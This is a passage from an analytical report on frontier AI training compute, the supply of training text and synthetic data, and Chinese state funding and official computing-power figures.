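| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | published size and tokens |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2026 | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ | published size, assumed tokens |
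| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate |

The largest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database is for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. It is about 47 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier, so growth averaged only about threefold a year. At fivefold a year, the largest run would by now be about 280 times the size of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was unusually large for its time, which makes later growth look slower, but the comparison is still a reason to doubt that the fivefold trend has continued to the present.

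The evidence is too thin to compare the leading developers reliably. Epoch AI has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. About half of the 1,102 notable models in its database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's largest training runs weren't necessarily smaller, since Epoch AI may have no estimates for them.

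At 20% utilisation, a training run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 275,000 H100e for 100 days. That is less than a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and its capacity has grown considerably since then. The size of its largest run therefore depends mainly on how OpenAI divides its compute between training, experiments and customers.

### Chinese models in 2026

Chinese and American training runs are easier to compare than the two countries' computing fleets. Chinese developers publish more about their models than most American developers do, but less about their fleets. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US developers so far, partly because Epoch's researchers know the US industry better.

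Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, with an average of 48 billion active parameters. The formula gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether Meituan's 50,000 Chinese chips could have done this. Meituan said the chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. If the chips reached 30% of their peak speed and lost some time to failures, the run would have taken about 33 days. That fits what Meituan disclosed, but it hasn't published the actual duration or utilisation.

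Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it used, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion, the number used for LongCat. They estimate that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the 2.2 × 10²⁵ that the simple formula gives. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, training took about twice as much compute.

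By these estimates, OpenAI used about 40 times as much compute to train GPT-6 Astra as Moonshot used for K3, and more than 90 times as much as Meituan used for LongCat. K3's training run used only slightly more compute than GPT-4's in 2023, but training methods have improved a great deal since then, so the same compute now produces a much better model. Some Western commentators describe K3 as frontier-class, though LongCat performs below the leading models.

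It is less clear how much compute DeepSeek used for V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Reuters reported that some of the training took place on Huawei's Ascend chips but didn't specify which stage. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that this many chips would be enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, but that doesn't show that the main run took place on Huawei hardware.

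If each of those Nvidia chips counts as 2.5 H100e, DeepSeek's Huawei fleet comes to about 10,000 H100e, well under 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so its total is higher by an unknown amount. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese companies together have 2.8 million H100e, slightly less than OpenAI and Anthropic had combined at the end of 2025.

Chinese developers could train larger models on domestic chips if they were willing to wait. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days, though it might take from 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five days. The experiments take longer than the final run, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think a developer would need 50,000–100,000 of Huawei's chips for much of a year to develop a model that size.

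### How long the leading developers can outgrow the industry

In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that the leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for only a few more years. The five US developers probably used less than half of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. The rest served recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller developers, Chinese companies and fields such as biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore still grow by taking a larger share, but once they have most of the total, they can grow only as fast as it does.

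The five developers used less than half of the world's running compute whether new chips take three or six months to install, though only narrowly with the longer delay. With a three-month delay, their 6.1 million H100e make up 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. A six-month delay lowers the world total to 12 million and also lowers the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, so the five have about 5.6 million, or 47%.

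Epoch AI gave an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. The result depends heavily on the growth rates:

| Growth of the two developers, per year | Growth of the world total, per year | Years until they use 40% | Years until they use 80% |
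|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The first row is Epoch AI's example. If growth in the world total slows to 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has since found for new chip sales, the two developers would reach 80% of the total much sooner, unless their own growth also slows. Two companies are unlikely to reach that share, because their competitors also want chips and have already signed long contracts for many of them.

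In May 2026 some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of the year. That would be 10–12 million H100e in total, at about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, or between a quarter and a third of the chips likely to be running by then, up from 18% a year earlier. The forecast looks too high for Anthropic, which would have to more than double its capacity within months if its third-quarter bill covered only about 2 million H100e.

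AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* also projected that computing power would become concentrated among the leading developers, with the largest two or three each reaching a 15–20% share by the end of 2027. OpenAI was at 11–15% at the end of 2025, so that part of the forecast looks reasonable. The forecast of 100 million H100e worldwide by the same date may be too low, since the total is on course to reach about half that by the end of 2026 and has recently been more than doubling each year.

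Money doesn't seem to be the most immediate limit, according to the analysis of Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay its compute bill for more than three and a half years at the third-quarter rate. But it has promised to spend several times that amount, so it is relying on continued revenue growth or more money from investors.

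The cost would become a much larger problem once the leading developers used most of the world's chips, because quadrupling their compute every year would then require the whole industry to quadruple its output every year. Even if each dollar kept buying 49% more computing power each year, as it has recently, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than 6% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

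Slower growth in compute would not stop AI progress. Companies that spent the same amount each year would still add chips, the chips would still improve, and researchers would still find ways to train better models with the same hardware. One developer could also keep growing quickly by taking over another's compute. Anthropic did this when it rented Colossus 1, which shifted about 280,000 H100e of capacity from SpaceXAI to Anthropic.

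## How much data models train on and how much exists

Models train on text, and the supply of text depends on how much people have written. The largest disclosed training sets grew from 300 billion tokens in 2020 to between 33 and 40 trillion in 2026. Chinese developers disclose training sets about as large as those US developers disclose, so the two countries look much closer in data than in chips or money. But the leading US developers no longer publish their figures and may use much more.

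### Disclosed training sets

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023). Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and the largest Llama 3 model, released a year later, on 15.6 trillion, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, twice as many as the previous generation, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

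| Model | Year | Training tokens, trillion | Active parameters, billion | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 0.3 | 175 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 15.6 | 405 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 | 37 | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | about 40 | 17 | 2,400 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 15.5 | 32 | 480 |
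| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 28.5 | 40 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 49 | 670 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 33.6 | 35 | 960 |
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 2026 | over 35 | 48 | 730 |

Most of these numbers come from the developers' own papers, including Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The numbers for Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5 come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a personal list that quotes developers' statements but contains some errors.

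The number of training tokens rose 120-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Qwen3, or about 2.6-fold a year. It then stopped rising. The largest count in the table for 2026, LongCat 2.0's, is slightly below Qwen3's.

The counts measure all the tokens a model processed, which is more than the distinct human writing in its training data. They can include repeated text, text written by other models, and images. For example, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot made the model by training K2 on about 15 trillion additional tokens of mixed images and text.

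OpenAI never published how much data it used to train GPT-4, and Google never did so for Gemini Ultra. Google still publishes this figure for its smaller open Gemma models, as do Microsoft, Nvidia and the US start-up Arcee for theirs. Chinese developers have mostly kept publishing it too, though not for Kimi K3, but they say little about where the text came from. DeepSeek's report on V4 names no datasets or licence sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

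### Why data needs grow with compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would suit a model with 100 billion parameters:

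6 × 100 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 100 times the compute, the developer should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, or 20 trillion tokens. The ideal amount of data therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the ideal training set grows about 2.2-fold a year.

By this rule, GPT-3 was far too large for its training set. But the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. Meta calculated that the best size for its Llama 3 compute budget was about 405 billion parameters, or 39 tokens per parameter. Microsoft AI runs most of its design experiments at 100–200 tokens per active parameter, which it describes as near the optimum.

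Most developers now train on well over the optimal number of tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining, because they also have to pay for inference. With the same 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, or 500 tokens per parameter. This model would be somewhat less capable than the 100-billion-parameter model, but would need only a fifth as much computation to generate each token. For a product with many users, the saving can be worth far more than the lost quality. Microsoft AI gives this reason for training its main models on 500–1,000 tokens per active parameter.

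The ratio of training tokens to parameters is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 670 tokens for each active parameter but only 21 for each of its 1.6 trillion total parameters.

### How much public text exists

For Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the world has the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They began with the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can find. Google's index has around 250 billion pages. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many training sets draw on. A token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly

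250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues give a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The median is higher than the simple product of the inputs, probably because the inputs are more likely to be far too low than far too high.

They then made two adjustments. Much of the web is spam, menus or near-copies of other pages, and they judged from filtering experiments that developers can use 10–40% of it without hurting the model. On the other hand, a model can usefully read the same text more than once, which they treat as multiplying the stock by three to five. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the result is

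510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens.

On these assumptions, the 300 trillion contains only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

A much larger amount is private. The same researchers estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets had been growing so quickly. Using it would also violate users' privacy, and no company has access to all of it. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* is more optimistic about private sources, pointing to the records that companies now connect to AI models and to people's conversations with chatbots.

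The stock of public text grows by at most about 10% a year, while Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. They combined that trend with a projection based on future compute and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Their median estimate was that a single training run would use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027 if developers used five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 if they used 100 times.

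### How the forecast has fared

In an earlier version of the forecast, published in 2022, the same group wrongly predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Stanford University's AI Index repeated the prediction in April 2024, although the study's leader did not expect AI companies to feel a shortage before the end of the decade.

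The 2022 estimate was only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, on the assumption that roughly half of good training text had to come from books, scientific papers and other edited sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than edited collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The discovery that models can learn from the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

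The newer forecast has been more accurate, though disclosed training sets have grown more slowly than the assumed 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would have grown from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 58 trillion in 2026. The largest set disclosed in 2026 has just over 35 trillion, about an eighth of the estimated stock.

Limited compute explains some of this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the 20-token rule, the right amount of data for that much compute is about 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used nearly six times that, so it had little to gain from collecting more text.

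The leading US developers have far more compute and could be much closer to the limit. OpenAI has not said how much text it used for GPT-6 Astra, but the outside estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model's training allows a rough calculation:

| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of the 300-trillion stock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56 trillion | 19% |
| 100 | 125 trillion | 42% |
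| 670, as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 325 trillion | 108% |

These figures assume that OpenAI used all the compute for this kind of training. If half went to reinforcement learning, each figure would be about 30% lower. Even then, OpenAI could hardly have matched DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to parameters using only human-written text without repeating any. It must have used fewer tokens per parameter, repeated a lot of text, or added text written by models.

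According to the forecast, using up the stock would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 53 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the largest runs grow three- to fivefold a year, they will reach that size between early 2029 and 2030, a little later than the median forecast. With fivefold overtraining, the threshold falls to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest run would pass it between late 2027 and mid-2028. The very largest runs are therefore still quite likely to face a shortage of human text before 2030. A shortage would not necessarily stop progress, since models improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026 while disclosed training sets hardly grew.

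### Repeating text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Villalobos and colleagues rely on experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that repeating text or adding computer code could make up for a cut of up to 75% in the supply of text. Each repetition helps less than the one before.

Larger models may benefit less. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of training text, one with extra science and mathematics and one that was about half code. Small models trained on the science mixture did better on a science test. Microsoft then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, one on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through training, even on the science test.

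The likely cause was two sources of high-quality science text that contained many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science mixture, or about 2.4 trillion tokens, and 0.3% of the other mixture. Microsoft thinks the larger model ran out of new things to learn from them, but it didn't test this directly, and the mixtures differed in other ways. If Microsoft is right, the threefold to fivefold allowance for repetition is too high for the largest models, and the effective stock is smaller than 300 trillion tokens.

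### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write training text, which they call synthetic data. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and code for Qwen3. It also used a model to extract text from many PDFs, which yielded trillions more. The PDF text is human writing that ordinary web collection had missed, so it adds new information that synthetic text may not.

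Other developers mostly rewrite existing pages. Nvidia had a model rewrite good web text using five different prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, according to the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of them synthetic. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* distinguishes Arcee's data from the usual kind of synthetic data, which teaches a smaller model to imitate another model's style.

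Rewriting text takes little computation compared with training. Nvidia used a model with 3 billion active parameters, and generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 2.1 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, around 2% of the computation needed to train Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens. The share of chip time was higher because the model also had to process the original pages and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

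The case against synthetic data is that rare facts and unusual styles may gradually disappear if each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed experiments up to 2024 that found diminishing and sometimes negative returns from repeated training on synthetic text. Mixing in human text reduced the problem. Synthetic data worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check answers and discard the wrong ones.

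Microsoft AI avoided synthetic text in the main stages of training MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. It argues that abilities copied from another model are less robust and make a worse starting point for long reinforcement learning. The model did learn from its own answers during reinforcement learning, so its training included some model-written text. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and Microsoft considers it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

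Developers in these cases built good models both with and without trillions of synthetic tokens. The models differ in size, compute and much else, so the cases don't show which approach is better. They also don't show how far synthetic text can extend the supply, because all the disclosed datasets are far smaller than 300 trillion tokens. Rewritten pages contain few new facts, so a dataset that is half synthetic probably holds less information than a fully human-written one of the same size.

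Developers will have to deal with model-written text even if they don't want it. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any disclosed training set. Much of this never appears on public websites, but enough does that DeepSeek and Microsoft both filter machine-generated pages out of their web data.

### Paying for text

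Paying people to write ordinary training text in bulk would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Text written for pay therefore has to be small in volume and valuable for some other reason, such as the expert knowledge it contains.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google sometimes paid for high-quality data. Microsoft also buys datasets but keeps its suppliers secret, partly for competitive reasons. Microsoft used more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than 160,000 coding questions in the later stages of training MAI-Thinking-1, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. If experts charged $100 per question, the coding set would cost $16 million and the science and mathematics set $500 million.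 Most of the science and mathematics questions probably came from existing material or automatic methods.

Licensing deals with publishers have been small compared with spending on compute. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

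Anthropic has paid far more for books. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle with authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was more than a fifth of what it spent on compute that year, but only about two weeks of compute spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. If the average book has 100,000 words, the books contain about 60 billion tokens, around 0.2% of a training set as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

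The settlement covered illegal copying, so it is not a market price for training data. The judge had ruled earlier that training on the books was itself fair use under US copyright law. The amount still gives some idea of how much money depends on whether training is fair use. At $3,000 a book, 30 trillion tokens would cost about $720 billion, nearly as much as the large US technology companies expected to invest in 2026.

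Developers who use only uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text have much less to work with. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) describe their *Common Corpus* as the largest open training set of such text. It has about 2 trillion tokens, roughly 6% of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

As of 2024, spending on data was tiny compared with spending on compute. Villalobos and colleagues expected that to reverse if data became the main obstacle. The figures available since then show no such reversal.

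### Practice environments

Reinforcement learning requires tasks for a model to attempt and a way to check the results. For a coding agent, this usually means a sandbox, a small computer system where the model can edit files and run programs without affecting anything else. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and testing Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. It could save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49.

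The number of distinct tasks was probably much smaller, since a model usually tries each task many times. Practice environments are useful when text is scarce because a single task can produce thousands of attempts, and the developer can keep training the model on them until it succeeds nearly every time. The main limits are then the compute needed to run the attempts and the work of building new tasks that are hard enough and that a computer can mark reliably.

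The technology news site The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. A billion dollars would be only a few per cent of the company's compute bill for 2026.

### Chinese text and the outputs of US models

Chinese developers have less text in their own language than US developers have in English. About 5% of the pages in Common Crawl are in Chinese, and more than 40% are in English. If the indexed web has the same share of Chinese, it contains roughly 25 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which 2.5 to 10 trillion would survive filtering. A developer that used only Chinese text would have to repeat it several times to fill a training set as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Much Chinese writing is also inside apps such as WeChat, where outside developers can't collect it.

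Chinese developers also train on foreign text, so this matters less than it might seem. Qwen3's training set covers 119 languages and dialects, and DeepSeek added more multilingual text for V4. Anyone can download Common Crawl, and Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) have published a further 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages. US export controls on chips do not limit access to such collections.

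DeepSeek says it trains on public information from the internet and on data licensed from other organisations. The Chinese government is trying to increase the supply of licensed data. Its National Data Administration, set up in 2023, encourages companies and public bodies to build "high-quality datasets" for fields such as medicine and manufacturing. Officials usually report the number of datasets and their storage size. Many contain images or sensor readings, so the official totals can't be converted into tokens or compared with the training sets of language models.

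Chinese developers may also save money by training on the outputs of American models, a form of distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The Decoder notes that DeepSeek's report on V4 doesn't confirm the suspicion, though the report does describe distillation from DeepSeek's own specialised models. Moonshot also trained nine "teacher" models of its own and combined what they had learned in Kimi K3. Distillation alone is therefore not evidence that a developer copied another company's model.

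Ten million copied answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 20 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of V4-Pro's training set, but token counts don't measure how useful the answers are. They would be most useful late in training, when a developer might otherwise pay experts to write examples. Copying answers could therefore save a Chinese company a good deal of money, though it wouldn't replace much of the text the company collects from the web.

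## Chinese government programmes and official computing figures

The Chinese state supports AI computing by buying shares in companies, lending through state banks, subsidising users and building data centres through state-owned telecoms operators. Official announcements include sums of up to 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) for 2026–2030, but most of that is forecast company investment. The government also publishes a national total for AI computing power, which converts to about 2.6 million H100e for September 2026.

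### Funds, loans and vouchers

| Programme | Announced size, billion yuan | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | 344 | 15 years from May 2024 | Shares in chip factories and their suppliers |
| National AI fund | 60 | from January 2025 | Shares in AI companies |
| National venture guidance fund | about 1,000 hoped for | 20 years from 2025 | Small stakes in young technology companies |
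| Bank of China's AI programme | 1,000 | five years from 2025 | Loans and other finance |
| Shanghai's computing vouchers | 0.6 | from July 2025 | Discounts on rented computing |

The finance ministry and the six largest state banks are among the chip fund's shareholders. The banks promised 114 billion yuan and have ten years to pay it. The fund's 344 billion yuan averages about 23 billion a year over its life, a third of Alibaba's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026. The chip fund is also the main investor in the national AI fund, so adding the two counts most of the AI fund's money twice.

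A guidance fund puts in some public money and raises the rest from local governments and private investors. The national fund started with 100 billion yuan from the central government, a tenth of its fundraising target. It can invest at most 50 million yuan in any one company, enough for about 300 H100s at the usual price, which may help a start-up but can't pay for a large data centre.

Bank lending involves larger sums, but borrowers have to repay it. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) argues that cheap central-bank funding for Chinese banks gives companies much larger subsidies than their US competitors get, but the subsidy is only the interest they save. If Bank of China lent the whole trillion yuan at two percentage points below the market rate, borrowers would save 20 billion yuan a year.

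Computing vouchers cover part of a company's bill for rented chips. Shanghai's 600 million yuan is about $88 million, less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in an average day of 2026. Smaller cities have schemes too. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, offers computing subsidies and has a 2 billion yuan guidance fund, mainly for power and computing infrastructure. The fund had paid out 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

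State-owned telecoms operators build data centres themselves. China Mobile, the largest, planned to spend about 37 billion yuan of its 151 billion yuan capital budget on computing in 2025. According to a Chinese broker's report on the telecoms industry, the operators' total capital spending is falling now that they have built most of their 5G networks, but the share going to computing is growing. China Electronics News reported that the three main operators had just over 94 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025, 88% more than a year earlier. That was about 6% of the official national total.

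### East Data, West Compute

In February 2022 the government launched East Data, West Compute, a plan to move computing from the crowded eastern provinces to western ones with cheaper land and more renewable energy. It set up eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres, including Horinger, where Huawei has its large campus.

Direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a report for the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security. Officials said this had led to more than 200 billion yuan of investment in total. Central government funds and very long-term treasury bonds pay for some of the national data infrastructure, but the investors also include Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, several state banks and Amazon's cloud division. Much of the money therefore already appears in company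 accounts.

Distance is a problem for the plan. Renting a private one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some tasks the line makes up 75% of the total cost. Some routes are also indirect, which adds delay. Data from the Qingyang cluster in Gansu travel west to Lanzhou before turning east. Model training and the processing of large batches of documents can tolerate such delays better than services that must respond to users immediately.

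The network has had some practical success. When Guangzhou was short of electricity in early 2026, the regional grid company had operators move less urgent computing to a data centre in Guizhou, according to *China stockt Investitionen im Stromnetz für KI-Entwicklung auf* (2026), a Chinese state media report.

According to Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, the energy plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as a source of electricity demand, whereas the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build efficiently. The new plan also encourages direct connections between data centres and wind or solar plants. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where much renewable power goes to waste, so the government has a reason to build there even when customers for the computing are scarce.

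### Plans for 2026–2030

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. At least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*). China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network (Nyheter24, 2026, *Kina förbereder AI-plan*). Government debt would be the main source of funding, supplemented by bank loans and private capital (Pires, 2026, *China planeia avançar com 295 mil milhões para construção de centros*). All of these details come from unnamed people familiar with a draft.

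The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, gave a larger figure on 31 July, when it said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The NDRC's spokesperson said that computing relies mainly on investment by companies. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the number to estimates by "relevant institutions". Some state media nevertheless reported the figure as money the country will invest.

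The NDRC wants to expand six kinds of network, including computing, water, electricity and underground pipes, partly to support a weak economy. It expects investment of 4 trillion yuan in computing and 5 trillion yuan in the pipes. The agency had rarely discussed computing at its press conferences before 2026, but did so three months in a row that summer. It also announced that construction would soon begin on a group of chip projects, some worth hundreds of billions of yuan.

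In September the industry ministry published its own five-year plan for information and communications, which projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, only 3% more than in the previous five years. This total covers mobile networks and fibre as well as computing, yet it is less than the NDRC expects for computing alone. Some of the difference arises because the ministry counts only telecoms operators and larger internet companies. Its figure also looks low because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would invest 2.6 trillion yuan in five years if they kept investing at their pace in the second quarter of 2026.

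### Why these sums can't be added to company spending

The national funds, Bank of China's programme and the three plans add up to 12.2 trillion yuan, or about $1.8 trillion. It would be badly misleading to compare this total with what the large US technology companies expected to spend in 2026, although it is more than twice as large.

The Chinese totals cover many years, while capex forecasts usually cover one. The NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan over five years is about $118 billion a year. Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion in 2026, so company spending could account for the entire NDRC forecast. The five-year total is also less than the large US companies expected to spend in 2026 alone.

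The same money can also appear in more than one figure. If the chip fund buys new shares in a chipmaker and the chipmaker spends the proceeds on a factory, the same yuan appears once as state investment and once as capital spending. A loan to a data-centre company leads to the same double counting. Announced sums can also be much larger than the sums paid out, as in Jiujiang, where the guidance fund had paid out 54% of its money.

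Spending on chip factories should be counted separately from cloud companies' capex, because the factories add to the supply of accelerators only after several years and many make chips for phones, cars or household appliances. The US equivalent is the capex of chipmakers such as Intel and Micron, plus government subsidies to them, none of which is in the hyperscalers' totals. A comparison that adds the chip fund to Alibaba's capex would need to add this US spending to Amazon's.

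Comparisons of company capex may still omit some public spending. Ma suggests large Chinese technology companies spend relatively little partly because they also use state-backed data centres. Aberdeen thinks company figures understate China's total because state telecoms operators and many smaller firms also contribute to it.

The draft plan for a national network gives a rough upper limit on how much state spending could narrow the gap with US companies. If the state spent 2 trillion yuan evenly over five years, and none of it overlapped with Moody's $140 billion, it would add about $59 billion a year. US companies would then outspend China by about four to one instead of nearly six to one. The real effect would be smaller, because some of the money would replace investment that China Mobile and China Telecom would have made anyway.

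### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials measure computing power in exaflops (EFLOPS), or 10¹⁸ operations per second. China had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing power, meaning computing for AI, at the end of September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). That was 146% more than a year earlier.

The number is meaningless without the number format. Most recent official totals are for 16-bit operations, while H100e uses 8-bit operations. An H100's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, or about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The September total therefore converts to

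2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 million H100e.

Mistakenly dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed would give only 1.3 million. The true total could be well below 2.6 million if data-centre operators report advertised speeds that assume half the numbers are zeros.

| Date | Official AI total, EFLOPS | Equivalent in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
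| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | 9.9 million |

Older official figures aren't comparable with newer ones. The industry ministry put China's total computing power at 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) put the AI total at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025. AI computing power can't have grown almost ninefold in half a year during a chip shortage. Hanso gives the earlier national totals in 32-bit operations, which chips perform more slowly than 16-bit ones, so officials probably switched to 16-bit operations. Even if real capacity doubled, the change of format would have multiplied the figure by more than four.

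The 16-bit totals are more believable. The official figure at the end of 2025 was 1.6 million H100e, near the 1.8 million estimated from chip counts. Legal imports and domestic production account for only about 1.1 million H100e, so the official figure probably includes many smuggled chips, or older ones that recent sales estimates leave out.

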